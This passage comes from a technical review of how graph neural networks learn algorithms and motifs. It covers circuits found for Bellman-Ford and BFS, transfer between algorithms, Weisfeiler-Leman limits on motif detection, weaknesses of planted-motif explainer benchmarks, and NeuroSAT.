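| 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |

The error grew three- to fivefold without the sparsity penalty but hardly changed with it, even though six steps are a harder test. In a 1,000-node graph, two steps reach only about 30 nodes, while six reach most, so the network must compute an actual distance for many more of them.

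Repetition works here because the network's output is a distance on the same scale as its input. If each pass overestimates distances by at most 1%, three passes overestimate them by at most about 3%. However, the two rounds must be repeated as a pair. For example, if the first round stores doubled distances and the second halves them, applying the first round twice to a path with edges of weight 3 and 6 gives 2 × (2 × 3 + 6) = 24 instead of 9.

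The test shows that the two-round block computes the same function later in the algorithm as at the start, which is one of the conditions for a subroutine. The training set made this easier, because most of its graphs started partway through the algorithm. Looping the network was also the researchers' decision.

### One distance, two answers

He et al. looked for shared parts in a network they trained on both shortest paths and reachability. Each node received the starting values for both Bellman-Ford and BFS. If the network ran both algorithms, its circuit would need connections from both inputs.

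MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432. Distances alone require ten, and the eleventh reads reachability off the distance:

reachability score = −0.2927 × z + 2.6463

Here z is the activation of a neuron that stores the distance on some scale, and a positive score means "reachable". The circuit needs all ten connections for distances, so it has none left for the BFS input and does not run BFS. Circuits from four other random starts worked the same way.

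According to the formula, the circuit should wrongly classify some nodes as unreachable when the edges leading to them have large weights. This prediction is calculated from the printed weights, not taken from an experiment. The score is 0 when z = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04, and the circuit classifies a node as unreachable when z is above that value. If z is the distance itself, a node at the end of two edges of weight 3 and 4 has a score of 0.60 and counts as reachable. With weights of 5 and 6, the score is −0.57 and the node counts as unreachable, although it is still two edges from the source. If z is instead c times the distance, the cut-off is at a distance of 9.04/c.

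The full network classified every test node correctly, so the test graphs did not expose this problem. The largest distance on the main training paths is 9, which would be just inside the cut-off if z were unscaled. One check would be to multiply all edge weights in the test graphs by ten, keeping distances below 1,000, the value that stands for infinity. Many of the circuit's answers should then change, even though reachability would stay the same. Another check is whether the 1.7% of nodes that the circuit gets wrong on its own are the most distant ones.

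Using distance to decide reachability can work, since a cut-off just below 1,000 would be correct on every graph the network is meant to accept. The two tasks share a finished distance, not a step that visits neighbours. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because one extra connection adds less to the penalty than a second search would.

This kind of sharing doesn't explain why adding BFS helped Veličković and colleagues' network find shortest paths. In He and colleagues' network, reachability depends on the distance, but training on both tasks lowered the test loss for distances only slightly, from 0.0578 with distances alone to 0.0519.

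### Overlapping circuits in a seven-task network

He and colleagues also trained a larger network on seven tasks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each task and one shared processor with 99,712 connections. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths by repeatedly fixing the distance to the closest remaining node. Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, by repeatedly adding the lowest-weight edge that reaches a new node. Articulation points and bridges are the nodes and edges whose removal disconnects the graph.

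| Task | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes | Inputs removed in the corrupted graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.90% | 98.25% | source, positions |
| DFS | 70.73% | 36.42% | source, positions |
| Dijkstra | 93.37% | 81.50% | source, positions, edge weights |
| Prim | 81.15% | 48.18% | source, positions, edge weights |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% | source, positions, edge weights |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% | positions |
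| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% | positions |

The researchers found a circuit for each task and compared every pair:

overlap = total |w| of connections in both circuits / total |w| of connections in either circuit

where w is a connection's weight. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped significantly, as did those for DFS, articulation points and bridges. He and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training on similar tasks together helps.

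The overlap may have a simpler cause. Attribution patching scores connections by how they respond to the corrupted inputs, and the table shows that Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford lost exactly the same inputs and were the only tasks to lose edge weights. Their circuits could overlap because all three contain the connections that carry edge weights, whatever the network then does with them.

BFS and DFS are a useful control because corruption also removed the same inputs from both, and both have to output each node's predecessor. If corruption alone determined overlap, their circuits should overlap strongly. He and colleagues don't list them among the strongly overlapping pairs, and instead group DFS with articulation points and bridges. This is evidence against corruption as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that the three tasks share a DFS step, because node positions could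 also account for the grouping. DFS uses positions to choose which neighbour to visit next, and positions were the only input removed for the other two tasks.

The network's accuracy is another reason for doubt. Textbook methods find articulation points and bridges by running DFS. On 80-node graphs, this network gets only 36% of DFS predecessors right but 97% of articulation points, so it probably doesn't find articulation points by running a correct DFS. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, since by a rough estimate only one node in twenty is an articulation point in random graphs this sparse. The circuits come from 16-node graphs, where the network's DFS output is right 71% of the time. When the network often gets a task wrong, a circuit for that task may be faithful to the network without containing the textbook step.

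The overlap score can also be high when two circuits share few connections. Suppose two circuits of 100 connections share ten, each with a weight of 1, and their other connections each have a weight of 0.05. Only 5% of the 190 distinct connections are shared, but the weighted overlap is 10 / (10 + 180 × 0.05), or 53%. A few strong connections near the input could produce such a score.

Even a large overlap between two circuits does not show what the shared part computes. In the joint network for distances and reachability, nine connections lead to the neuron that holds the distance, and one more leads from it to each output. The two circuits therefore share nine of 11 connections (82%). The network never runs BFS, but someone who saw only this number could conclude that BFS and Bellman-Ford share a search step.

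Circuits in language models can also share many components without being equally faithful, meaning that they reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared circuits that two methods, EAP and EAP-IG, found for six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Both methods' circuits shared many components with reference circuits, but those from EAP-IG were more faithful. Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace testing faithfulness.

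### Does learning one algorithm help with another?

If tasks share subroutines, training on one should help with another. According to Numeroso, learning several algorithms together improves results on unfamiliar inputs because a network can identify and use the subroutines the algorithms share.

Training one network on several algorithms does not always help. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* compared twelve separate message-passing networks with one trained on all twelve tasks. The average score fell from 75.2% to 71.6%. DFS dropped from 38.7% to 29.7% and Bellman-Ford from 63.8% to 59.2%, while topological sorting, which orders nodes so that every edge points forward, rose from 66.0% to 71.3%. One cause may be that the algorithms' step-by-step labels conflict. BFS and Bellman-Ford have the same labels for 75% of nodes, but DFS agrees with each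 of them on only 30%.

The same paper introduces a method that decides which tasks should share each layer, based on how well they train together. The method grouped Bellman-Ford with BFS, and Dijkstra with Prim. In the seven-task network, Bellman-Ford's circuit overlapped with those of Dijkstra and Prim instead. The two studies used different networks, but one would expect this difference if removing edge weights had shaped the circuits.

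Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues came closer to transferring a learned part from one algorithm to another in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?* (2021). They trained a processor on Prim with full traces, then reused it for Dijkstra with only the final answers as a training signal. The two algorithms use the same loop, but Prim ranks a node by the weight of the edge that reaches it, while Dijkstra adds that weight to the distance so far. A processor that had learned the loop from Prim should therefore need only a new ranking rule for Dijkstra.

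The researchers trained on 20-node graphs. The table gives the share of wrong predecessors for their more flexible design, in which each task has its own edge encoder. That encoder could supply the missing addition.

| How the network learned Dijkstra | 20 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.5% | 38.8% |
| Prim processor, weights frozen | 6.3% | 89.5% |
| Prim processor, weights free to change | 3.4% | 96.2% |
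| Frozen Prim processor beside a new one | 6.0% | 77.9% |
| Trained jointly with Prim | 1.9% | 28.2% |

Every way of reusing the Prim processor did worse than training from scratch. Joint training did better on large graphs, though for Dijkstra the gain was within the variation between graph types. The gain was much clearer for finding the most reliable path, where a path's score is the product of its edges' reliabilities. On this task, joint training with a related algorithm cut the error on 100-node graphs from 76% to 26.7%.

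Xhonneux and colleagues also tried to isolate the steps that Prim, Dijkstra and DFS have in common by training one processor on all three, with a separate encoder for each. When they placed this processor beside a new one and trained the pair on most reliable paths, the error on 100-node graphs was 75.8%, no better than training from scratch.

The processors may have contained reusable parts despite these failures. As the researchers point out, the new encoder may not have learned the form of input that the old processor required. The success of joint training is equally indirect evidence about reuse. The researchers attribute it to weights being more likely to extrapolate when they must also work for a second algorithm, and this could happen without any common subroutine.

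### Assembling separately trained steps

A designer can avoid incompatible inputs by fixing the form of every input and output in advance. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* does this with the single-node instructions described earlier. Each instruction has the form "if these bits have these values, set those bits", and the design divides a node's bits into private memory and message slots.

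Suppose, for example, that two connected nodes have to compute whether both their bits are 1. One instruction copies a node's bit into the message slot reserved for that node. Message passing then fills both slots at both nodes, and another instruction sets the result to 1 if both slots contain 1. The network carries out the whole procedure although its training examples contained only the individual instructions.

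This is recombination, but the researchers planned it by choosing the instructions, the slots and the order of operations. Each algorithm also has its own set of training instructions. The design rounds every value to 0 or 1 before nodes exchange messages. In tests on complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes, versions that left out this rounding or applied it later became less accurate as the graphs grew, because small errors from many neighbours could flip a bit.

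The experiments with learned instructions covered only message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on until every node has it. Averaging enough trained networks gave perfect accuracy on all trees of seven nodes. For BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford, the researchers checked that the instructions were correct, but running the learned versions would have taken too much computing power.

Researchers have started to combine circuits from other kinds of network that were not trained for this purpose. *CircuitTree* (2026) extracts circuits from a network that recognises the individual sounds of English and combines them into a classifier for syllables. According to the paper, earlier attempts combined at most a handful of circuits and tested only whether the combination could still do the original tasks.

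### A transplant test

Nobody appears to have taken a circuit out of one trained GNN and made it work in another network or task. An experiment on language models suggests some of the controls such a test would need. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied tasks such as counting forward or backward through weekdays, months and musical notes. They found a separate circuit for each of seven tasks in a Qwen model, and the circuits shared few neurons (median overlap 0.122).

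They then ran the model on one task and set the neurons in another task's circuit to zero. Next, they replaced the zeros with the values those neurons had when the model ran the other task. A score of 0 means these values repaired none of the damage from zeroing the neurons, and a score of 1 means they repaired all of it. Across 42 ordered pairs of tasks, values from a run with the same shift, such as two steps forward, scored 0.651 higher than values from a run with a different shift.

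Desai and Pendharkar read this as evidence that the transplanted values carry a compatible operation, but the values could instead carry an approximate answer. The researchers matched the starting points of the two runs, so a different shift also led to a different end point. A better control would keep the end point and change the shift. For example, "two days after Wednesday" and "one day before Saturday" both give Friday. If only values from the first could repair a task that moves two steps forward, that would show that the operation itself matters.

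For a GNN, a researcher could move the weights themselves, which leaves no doubt that the operation has moved. The simplest case is to move the second round of one Bellman-Ford network into another. Suppose the host's first round stores doubled distances, but the donor's second round takes tripled ones as input. On a path with weights 3 and 6, the combined network returns (2 × 3 + 3 × 6) / 3 = 8 instead of 9. Multiplying the host's stored distance by 1.5 corrects this. The adapter between the two parts should therefore be able to only choose a neuron and rescale it, since a larger adapter could learn to do the computation itself.

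A new task would be a stronger test. One could ask whether a node v lies on a shortest path from s to t, which is true when

d(s,v) + d(v,t) = d(s,t)

In the four-node example, the shortest path from s to a has length 3. Node b lies on it because 1 + 2 = 3, but c does not because 6 + 3 = 9. A researcher could get all the distances by running a frozen Bellman-Ford block once from s and once from t, and would then only need to train a small function that compares them. If the block is a subroutine, the combined network should also work on graphs larger than those used to train the comparison, if the block runs for enough rounds.

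The same network should fail with an untrained block, or with one trained to find the path whose narrowest edge is widest. Training a new block from scratch on the same examples would show how much the transplant saved. The reachability part of He and colleagues' joint network would be another good comparison. It was perfect on its own test set, but it would keep its cut-off when transplanted, so in a graph with long edges it should miss nodes that a real BFS would find.

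## Do networks trained to recognise a pattern detect that pattern?

A network can label graphs by motif with almost perfect accuracy without detecting the motif. It may instead respond to something that accompanies the motif in the data, such as how many neighbours each node has. Plain message passing sometimes cannot detect the motif, because it can produce exactly the same vectors for a graph with the motif and a graph without it.

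### What message passing can tell apart

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, which dates from 1968, checks whether two graphs could be the same graph with its nodes in a different order. Every node starts with a colour that represents its label, or all nodes start with the same colour if they have no labels. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its old colour and on the collection of its neighbours' colours:

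new colour(v) = HASH( colour(v), colours of all neighbours of v )

The function HASH returns a different colour for each distinct input. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have a given colour, they are different graphs. If they never do, the test can't tell them apart.

A round of message passing works the same way, with vectors in place of colours. After k rounds, two nodes that share a colour therefore also share a vector, whatever the network's weights. For example, if the nodes have no distinguishing features, every node in a pair of separate triangles gets the same vector as every node in a single six-node cycle.

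| | Two triangles | Six-node cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and edges | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Neighbours of each node | 2 | 2 |
| Different colours after any number of rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Triangles | 2 | 0 |
| Two-edge paths, extra edges allowed | 6 | 6 |
| Two-edge paths, no extra edges | 0 | 6 |

Every node has two neighbours of its own colour, so each round gives all twelve nodes the same new colour. A network likewise gives them all the same vector, and pooling six equal vectors gives the same result for both graphs. No weights can therefore produce a triangle detector that classifies both graphs correctly. A neuron that appears to detect triangles in such a network must be responding to something else that correlates with triangles in the data.

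The last two rows of the table show a related limit. A node with d neighbours is the middle of d(d − 1)/2 two-edge paths, so a network can count these paths from degrees alone. It can't count just the paths whose ends are not joined, which are called induced copies. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) gives pairs of graphs that these networks cannot distinguish for other patterns. According to *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025), plain message passing cannot count the induced copies of any pattern with three or more nodes.

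Numbering the nodes removes the limit. Suppose each node sends its neighbours a list of its own neighbours. In a triangle, node 1 receives the list {1, 3} from node 2. Node 3 is also a neighbour of node 1, so the three nodes form a triangle. In the six-node cycle, node 1 receives {1, 3} from node 2 and {1, 5} from node 6, and neither list contains another neighbour of node 1. But the numbering is arbitrary, so the network also has to learn to give the same answer under every numbering.

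Random numbers can also identify nodes. In *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally* (2025), a network with random noise at each node learned to count cycles of three to six nodes, but plain message passing did not. Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro proved in *Counting Graph Substructures with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) that GNNs can learn to count cycles and cliques (groups of nodes that are all connected to one another).

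Another solution is to run the network once for each node, with that node marked. If the marked node is in a triangle, two of its neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and the network can now detect this from the messages. These networks still cannot count the cycles of more than four nodes that pass through a given node. They also may not learn to use their greater capacity. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that more powerful networks trained to count patterns failed after small changes to a graph's edges, and on graphs unlike those in training.

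### Counting patterns in real molecules

Pairs of graphs that message passing cannot tell apart are rare in practice. In *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025) trained ordinary GNNs with four rounds of message passing to count 14 small patterns in seven sets of molecules. They removed input features that described rings or other substructures. The AUC for distinguishing different counts ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, and the average error relative to the true count was at most 17%.

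This is possible because molecules are irregular. Two rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test sort the 4,337 distinct molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset into 4,274 groups, and four rounds separate them all. For more than 97% of atoms, the colour the test assigns after k + 2 rounds also determines the exact structure within k steps of the atom, for k up to 3.

A network could therefore count a pattern by recognising each kind of neighbourhood and looking up how many copies it contains. One of Pellizzoni and colleagues' proofs uses such a construction. It would work for any local property, so it is a lookup table rather than a detector for one pattern. It would also generalise poorly. The Mutagenicity molecules have about 131,000 atoms and 43,750 colours after four rounds, or about three atoms per colour, so a new molecule would often contain colours absent from training.

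Pellizzoni and colleagues also describe an algorithm, which GNNs can simulate, for finding patterns without cycles. It builds up a match from the pattern's outermost nodes, and the main difficulty is to avoid using the same atom twice. Suppose the pattern is carbon–oxygen–carbon and the search ends at one of the carbons. Methanol doesn't contain this pattern, because it has only one carbon and one oxygen (ignoring hydrogen). But the carbon receives a message that the oxygen has a carbon neighbour, and the algorithm could mistake that neighbour for a second carbon when it is the same atom.

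The algorithm prevents this by passing on Weisfeiler-Leman colours. The carbon rejects the match if the reported carbon has the same colour as it does. The algorithm then gives the right answer for methanol but not for dimethyl ether. The two carbons in dimethyl ether are in equivalent positions on either side of the oxygen, so they share a colour and the algorithm rejects a real match. Ending the search at the oxygen would solve this short case, but longer patterns have the same problem.

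The algorithm could find most matches for most of the patterns with two or three rounds of colouring. It would have missed every match for one pattern in a peptide dataset, yet the networks trained on that dataset had an AUC of at least 0.88 on all 14 patterns. Pellizzoni and colleagues did not explain how networks count patterns that the algorithm misses, or test whether any trained network runs the algorithm.

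Pellizzoni and colleagues did rule out one shortcut. The degrees of a graph's nodes determine how many stars it contains (a star is a centre joined to some of its neighbours), and star counts might help to predict other patterns. The researchers therefore generated 2,000 graphs of 96 nodes with the same list of degrees, so that every graph had the same number of stars of each size. The AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 for the five patterns they tested, so the networks must have used more than the list of degrees.

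### Planted motifs and explanations

Most studies of pattern recognition use graphs in which the researchers have planted a motif, so they know which pattern the network should detect. In BA-Shapes, a widely used benchmark, 80 five-node houses are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and extra random edges add noise. The network must classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or not in a house. Tree-Cycles is similar, but has 80 six-node cycles attached to a binary tree.

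Researchers mainly use these benchmarks to test explainers such as GNNExplainer, which score the edges around a node by their importance to the network's answer. The house benchmark treats the six edges of the house as the correct explanation. The usual measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a random house edge receives a higher score than a random edge from elsewhere. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) automates this approach by counting every planted motif within the network's reach as part of the correct explanation, whether or not the network uses it. *GraphFramEx* criticised the field in the same year for relying on a few inadequate synthetic datasets, but *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) still scores explanations by how highly they rank the planted motif's nodes.

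Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, showed that ROC AUC makes explanations look better than they are. Suppose a node has 600 edges near it, and an explainer gives the six highest scores to irrelevant edges and the next six to the edges of the house. Each house edge outranks 588 of the 594 irrelevant edges, so the ROC AUC is 0.99, although none of the top six edges is correct. Precision is the share of highly ranked edges that are correct, and a measure based on it gave much lower scores in their tests of GNNExplainer.

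| Node | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC | Motif edges in the top 6 | Motif edges in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 65% | 98% |
| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 51% | 82% |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 57% | 75% |
| Six-node cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 52% | 97% |

The six-edge cut-off gives explainers some help because it is based on the size of the planted motif. The selected edges also often failed to reproduce the network's answer. When the network received only GNNExplainer's six edges, its predicted class changed for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house.

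A more basic problem is that the network may not need the whole house. Himmelhuber and colleagues gave a three-layer GCN different fragments of the graph and recorded its predictions. The network nearly always labelled left-shoulder nodes correctly when given only the triangle or only the square, as it did with the whole house. It was also about as confident with these fragments, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. The smaller shapes are therefore more likely to be the correct explanation, and Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend searching for the smallest motif that is enough for a correct prediction before evaluating any explainer.

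The comparison is also weak if the nodes have no distinguishing features. Every node in an isolated triangle or square has two neighbours, so message passing then gives them all the same vector, and the network has to make the same prediction for both fragments. Their equal success would follow from the architecture and would not show that the network uses either shape.

Other benchmarks also allow shortcuts. In BA-2Motifs, the network must tell whether a graph contains a house or a five-node cycle. The house has one more edge, so counting edges is enough if the rest of the graph always has the same number of edges. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each node's features include the number of triangles it belongs to. Only the house contains a triangle, so the input nearly gives away the answer.

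### What agreement with the motif can establish

Four simple cases show why a score for how well an explanation matches the planted motif can't be credited to the network or the explainer alone.

| What the network uses | What the explainer returns | Agreement with the house |
|---|---|---|
| The whole house | The edges the network uses | High |
| The whole house | Unrelated edges | Low |
| Only the triangle | The edges the network uses | Partial, 3 of 6 edges |
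| Only the triangle | All edges in any dense area nearby | High |

An explainer can score highly for highlighting the house whether or not the network uses it, and an accurate explainer scores lower if the network uses only the triangle. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also describes a network that outputs "motif A" by default and switches only when it detects motif B. No explainer could correctly identify motif A as the reason for that network's output, because the network never checks for it.

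Planted motifs may still be useful for ranking explainers when no better test is available. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations on three datasets both by how well they agreed with the motif and by whether they were necessary and sufficient for the network's answer. The two kinds of score were strongly correlated, but this doesn't show what any particular network detects.

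Some GNNs produce an explanation while computing each answer, so they should not need a separate explainer. Christiansen and colleagues compared these explanations with random parts of the graph of the same size. One network classified BA-2Motifs perfectly, but deleting its explanation from the graph changed only 1% of its answers, while deleting a random part changed 50%. Two other networks did better than chance when given only their explanations. The unrelated explanations that Azzolin and colleagues described in 2026 can occur even in networks with the best achievable accuracy. They can arise in ordinary training as well as through deliberate manipulation, and most existing measures can miss them.

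### A classifier that accepts the wrong motifs

A more direct test is to ask which graphs a network accepts. In *GNNInterpreter*, Wang and Shen (2022) trained a three-layer GCN on graphs that contained one of four motifs or none. Two of the motifs were Complete-4, which is four nodes all joined to each other, and House-X, which is a house with both diagonals drawn in its square. Each node had one of five colours. The network's test accuracy was 99.64%.

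GNNInterpreter then looked for graphs that the network would assign to each class. It gives every possible edge a probability and adjusts these probabilities to raise the network's score for the class. A second term in the objective discourages unrealistic graphs by keeping the graph's vector close to the class average in the training data. For Complete-4 and House-X, the method produced graphs that did not match the motif, although the network assigned them to the class with certainty.

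Wang and Shen compared these graphs with the real motifs and proposed simpler rules. The rule for Complete-4 was that every node has three neighbours in different colours. The rule for House-X specified how many neighbours nodes of each colour should have. To test the rules, they built wrong motifs that satisfied them and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs.

| Target class | Wrong motifs | Graphs accepted with a wrong motif | Graphs accepted with the true motif |
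|---|---|---|---|
| House-X | 8 | 2,749 to 4,403 of 5,000 | 4,990 of 5,000 |
| Complete-4 | 7 | 2,969 to 3,033 for six motifs, 2 for the other | 5,000 of 5,000 |

A network with a test error rate of 0.4% therefore accepted most of these wrong motifs more than half the time. But the proposed rules are only part of what it learned. It almost never accepted one wrong version of Complete-4 that satisfied the rule, and it accepted the true motifs more often than any of the wrong ones.

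Such a rule was good enough because, in training, the network never had to reject a wrong motif with the right degrees. The training graphs without a motif contained a damaged one, a real motif with one edge removed. Removing an edge lowers the degrees of two nodes, so the network could reject every damaged motif by checking degrees and colours.

In some cases, Wang and Shen's network could not have learned to tell a graph that contains Complete-4 from one that doesn't. For example, a cube's corners can be given four colours so that opposite corners share a colour. Each corner then has one neighbour in each of the other three colours, as does each node of Complete-4 when its nodes have those four colours. Message passing therefore gives each corner the same vector as the Complete-4 node of the same colour, even though the cube contains no triangles. The network averaged the node vectors,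 so it would have given the two isolated graphs the same score whatever its weights were.

*GIN-Graph* (2025) uses a different method to generate graphs. On the same kind of task, it produced all the correct motifs, whereas GNNInterpreter failed on three of them, so some of GNNInterpreter's odd graphs may reflect its search method. But the 5,000-graph tests don't depend on how Wang and Shen found the wrong motifs. A network can give its highest score to a real motif and still accept many others, and a method that generates only the real motif would not reveal this fault.

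In a similar experiment on molecules, Wang and Shen's network classified compounds as mutagenic (likely to cause genetic mutations) or not. They attached 15 atoms to each of 1,000 random graphs and varied how many nitro groups, NO₂, these atoms formed. The network classified 16 of the 1,000 graphs as mutagenic when they had no nitro groups, 35 when they had one, 242 with three and 929 with five. Its default answer is non-mutagenic, and a single nitro group rarely changes that. The answer depends more on how many nitro groups are present than on whether there are any.

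### Neurons as concept detectors

A motif detector inside a network might be a neuron that is active at the nodes of the motif and nowhere else. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2023), Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues searched for such neurons in trained GNNs. For each dataset, they chose simple concepts, such as whether a node is a certain type of atom, is next to one, or has more than a certain number of neighbours. A search program combined these concepts with AND, OR and NOT to find the best description of each neuron.

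To score a description, the program applies a threshold to the neuron's activations, which gives a set of active nodes. It then calculates

score = (nodes in both sets / nodes in either set) × (activation in both sets / total activation)

where the two sets are the active nodes and the nodes that fit the description. Suppose a neuron has activations of 5, 4, 3, 0 and 0 at five nodes, and the threshold is 2. The first three nodes are active. If the description fits the first, second and fourth nodes, the sets share two of four nodes. The shared nodes have 9 of the 12 units of activation, so the score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A perfect description scores 1.

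In a model that classified mutagenic compounds, one neuron matched the nitro group with a score of 0.93. It is plausibly a nitro-group detector, because the input includes atom types and the atoms of a nitro group are direct neighbours. Three other neurons that contributed to the "mutagenic" answer scored between 0.45 and 0.53. In a model that classified film actors' networks as action or romance, many neurons had a perfect score of 1, but their descriptions involved only node degree.

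Xuanyuan and colleagues also describe a neuron that detects carbon rings. Their network received atom types and bonds and ran three rounds of message passing. After three rounds, the middle atom of a seven-carbon chain has the same vector as an atom in a six-carbon ring with nothing attached. The neuron therefore can't distinguish rings from long chains in general. It may work well on this dataset because long carbon chains are uncommon there. Running the network on a few molecules with such chains would test this explanation.

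A good description of when a neuron is active may also explain little about its role. In the film network, one neuron was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and favoured "action". Another was active at nodes with at most five neighbours and favoured "romance". If the two have similar strengths, they cancel out wherever both are active, so only nodes with six or seven neighbours affect the answer, which neither description shows on its own. Xuanyuan and colleagues likewise suggest that the network relied on small differences in community size.

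Their other results give further reasons not to equate a high score with a subroutine. In two tasks, the neurons that most influenced the answer typically scored about 0.5, so the simple descriptions fitted them only moderately well. At least three neurons responded to nitro groups, so removing one neuron at a time was uninformative. Longer training also lowered the scores, sometimes without changing test accuracy. Untrained message passing already computes simple local properties, so training may contribute little to a neuron that fits its description perfectly.

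### A test set of near misses

A better test would use wrong motifs that match the real one in size and degrees. For the house, call the top node t, the shoulders l and r, and the bottom corners p and q. The edges are t–l, t–r, l–r, l–p, r–q and p–q, so the shoulders have degree 3 and the other nodes degree 2. Only one other five-node graph has the same degrees. It has no triangle, and its two degree-3 nodes are each joined to all three remaining nodes but not to each other.

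Rerouting edges produces other near misses. If x–y is an edge far from the house, replacing p–q and x–y with p–x and q–y removes the house's square but keeps every node's degree the same. Replacing t–l and x–y with t–x and l–y instead removes the triangle and keeps the square. If x has the same degree as l, and y the same degree as t, this second swap also preserves the degrees of every node's neighbours, which makes the test harder.

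The table shows which motifs a network would accept under five rules, assuming the rest of the graph contains no triangles, squares or adjacent degree-3 nodes that would trigger a rule. It leaves out the edge that attaches the motif.

| Motif | Correct degrees | Adjacent nodes of degree 3 | Triangle | Square | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
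| The other graph with the same degrees | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| House with p–q rerouted | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| House with t–l rerouted | accept | accept | reject | accept | reject |

Each rule gives a different column, so the pattern of acceptances shows which of the five rules a network follows, if any. Comparing triangles with squares matters because Pertl and colleagues found that networks often represent the two in nearly the same direction. A network might also require a triangle and a square without checking that they belong to the same house. To test this, a researcher could plant two houses and reroute edge p–q in one and edge t–l in the other, so that the graph contains both shapes but no house.

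Researchers should attach each motif to the same node of the same base graphs, as in Wang and Shen's experiment, so that only the motif differs. They should report how often the network accepts each kind of near miss, because an average over all graphs could hide a complete failure on one kind. Adding near misses to the training data might improve the network, but researchers should keep at least one kind for testing, because the network could learn a separate exception for each kind in the training data.

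The set should also include a pair of graphs that plain message passing cannot separate. The first graph is two intact houses, with the nodes of the second house marked by a prime. The second graph is the same except that the edges t–l′ and t′–l replace t–l and t′–l′. This change joins the two triangles into a single six-node cycle and leaves both squares intact. Every node still has neighbours with the same roles, so both graphs get the same colours in every round. A message-passing network without distinguishing node features must therefore give both the same answer. If it gives different answers, the graphs differ in some other way, which the researcher should find before concluding that the network detects houses.

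## What do graph networks learn when no algorithm is prescribed?

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which algorithm or motif to look for. Many GNNs instead learn from final answers to problems that several methods could solve, or that nobody knows how to solve well. Researchers then have to infer the procedure from the network itself. For logical satisfiability, the best-studied case, they have mostly tracked how the network's vectors change from round to round, and these changes fit at least two different algorithms.

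### Satisfiability from one bit per problem

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the three clauses

x₁ or x₂;  not x₁;  not x₂

can't all hold, because the last two make the first one false. Changing "not x₂" to "x₂" makes the formula satisfiable, with x₁ false and x₂ true.

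Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a GNN called NeuroSAT on graphs of such formulas. Each literal and each clause is a node. One type of edge joins each clause to its literals, and another joins each literal to its negation. In every round, the clauses receive messages from their literals, and then the literals receive messages from their clauses and their negations. After 26 rounds, a small network turns each literal's vector into a number, and NeuroSAT averages these numbers to predict whether the formula is satisfiable.

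This yes-or-no label was the only training signal. To prevent shortcuts, Selsam and colleagues trained on pairs of formulas that differed, like the two above, only in the sign of one literal. The formulas had 10 to 40 variables. On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

On satisfiable formulas, the network typically gave a low-confidence "unsatisfiable" for several rounds and then switched abruptly to a confident "satisfiable". When it switched, the literals' vectors formed two clusters, one for true literals and one for false. Selsam and colleagues separated the clusters, tried both ways of labelling them, and got a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. This is stronger than most probing results, because the clustering step has no access to the formula and can't solve it, so the solution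 must come from the vectors. A random guess would be very unlikely to succeed, since 40 variables allow about a trillion assignments and *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of only seven solutions in similar formulas of up to 40 variables.

NeuroSAT's procedure also keeps working beyond the training conditions. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many rounds. It solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded other problems, such as graph colouring. Survey propagation, a standard hand-written message-passing method for SAT, solved none of these on its own. Selsam and colleagues concluded that NeuroSAT uses a qualitatively different algorithm. The result rules out a close copy of survey propagation, but not other known methods.

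The training data strongly affects what the network learns. When Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on formulas whose contradictions all came from three small patterns, it reached 100% accuracy in a different way. The literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time, and the researchers suspected that the network had memorised the three patterns.

### Does the network solve a relaxation?

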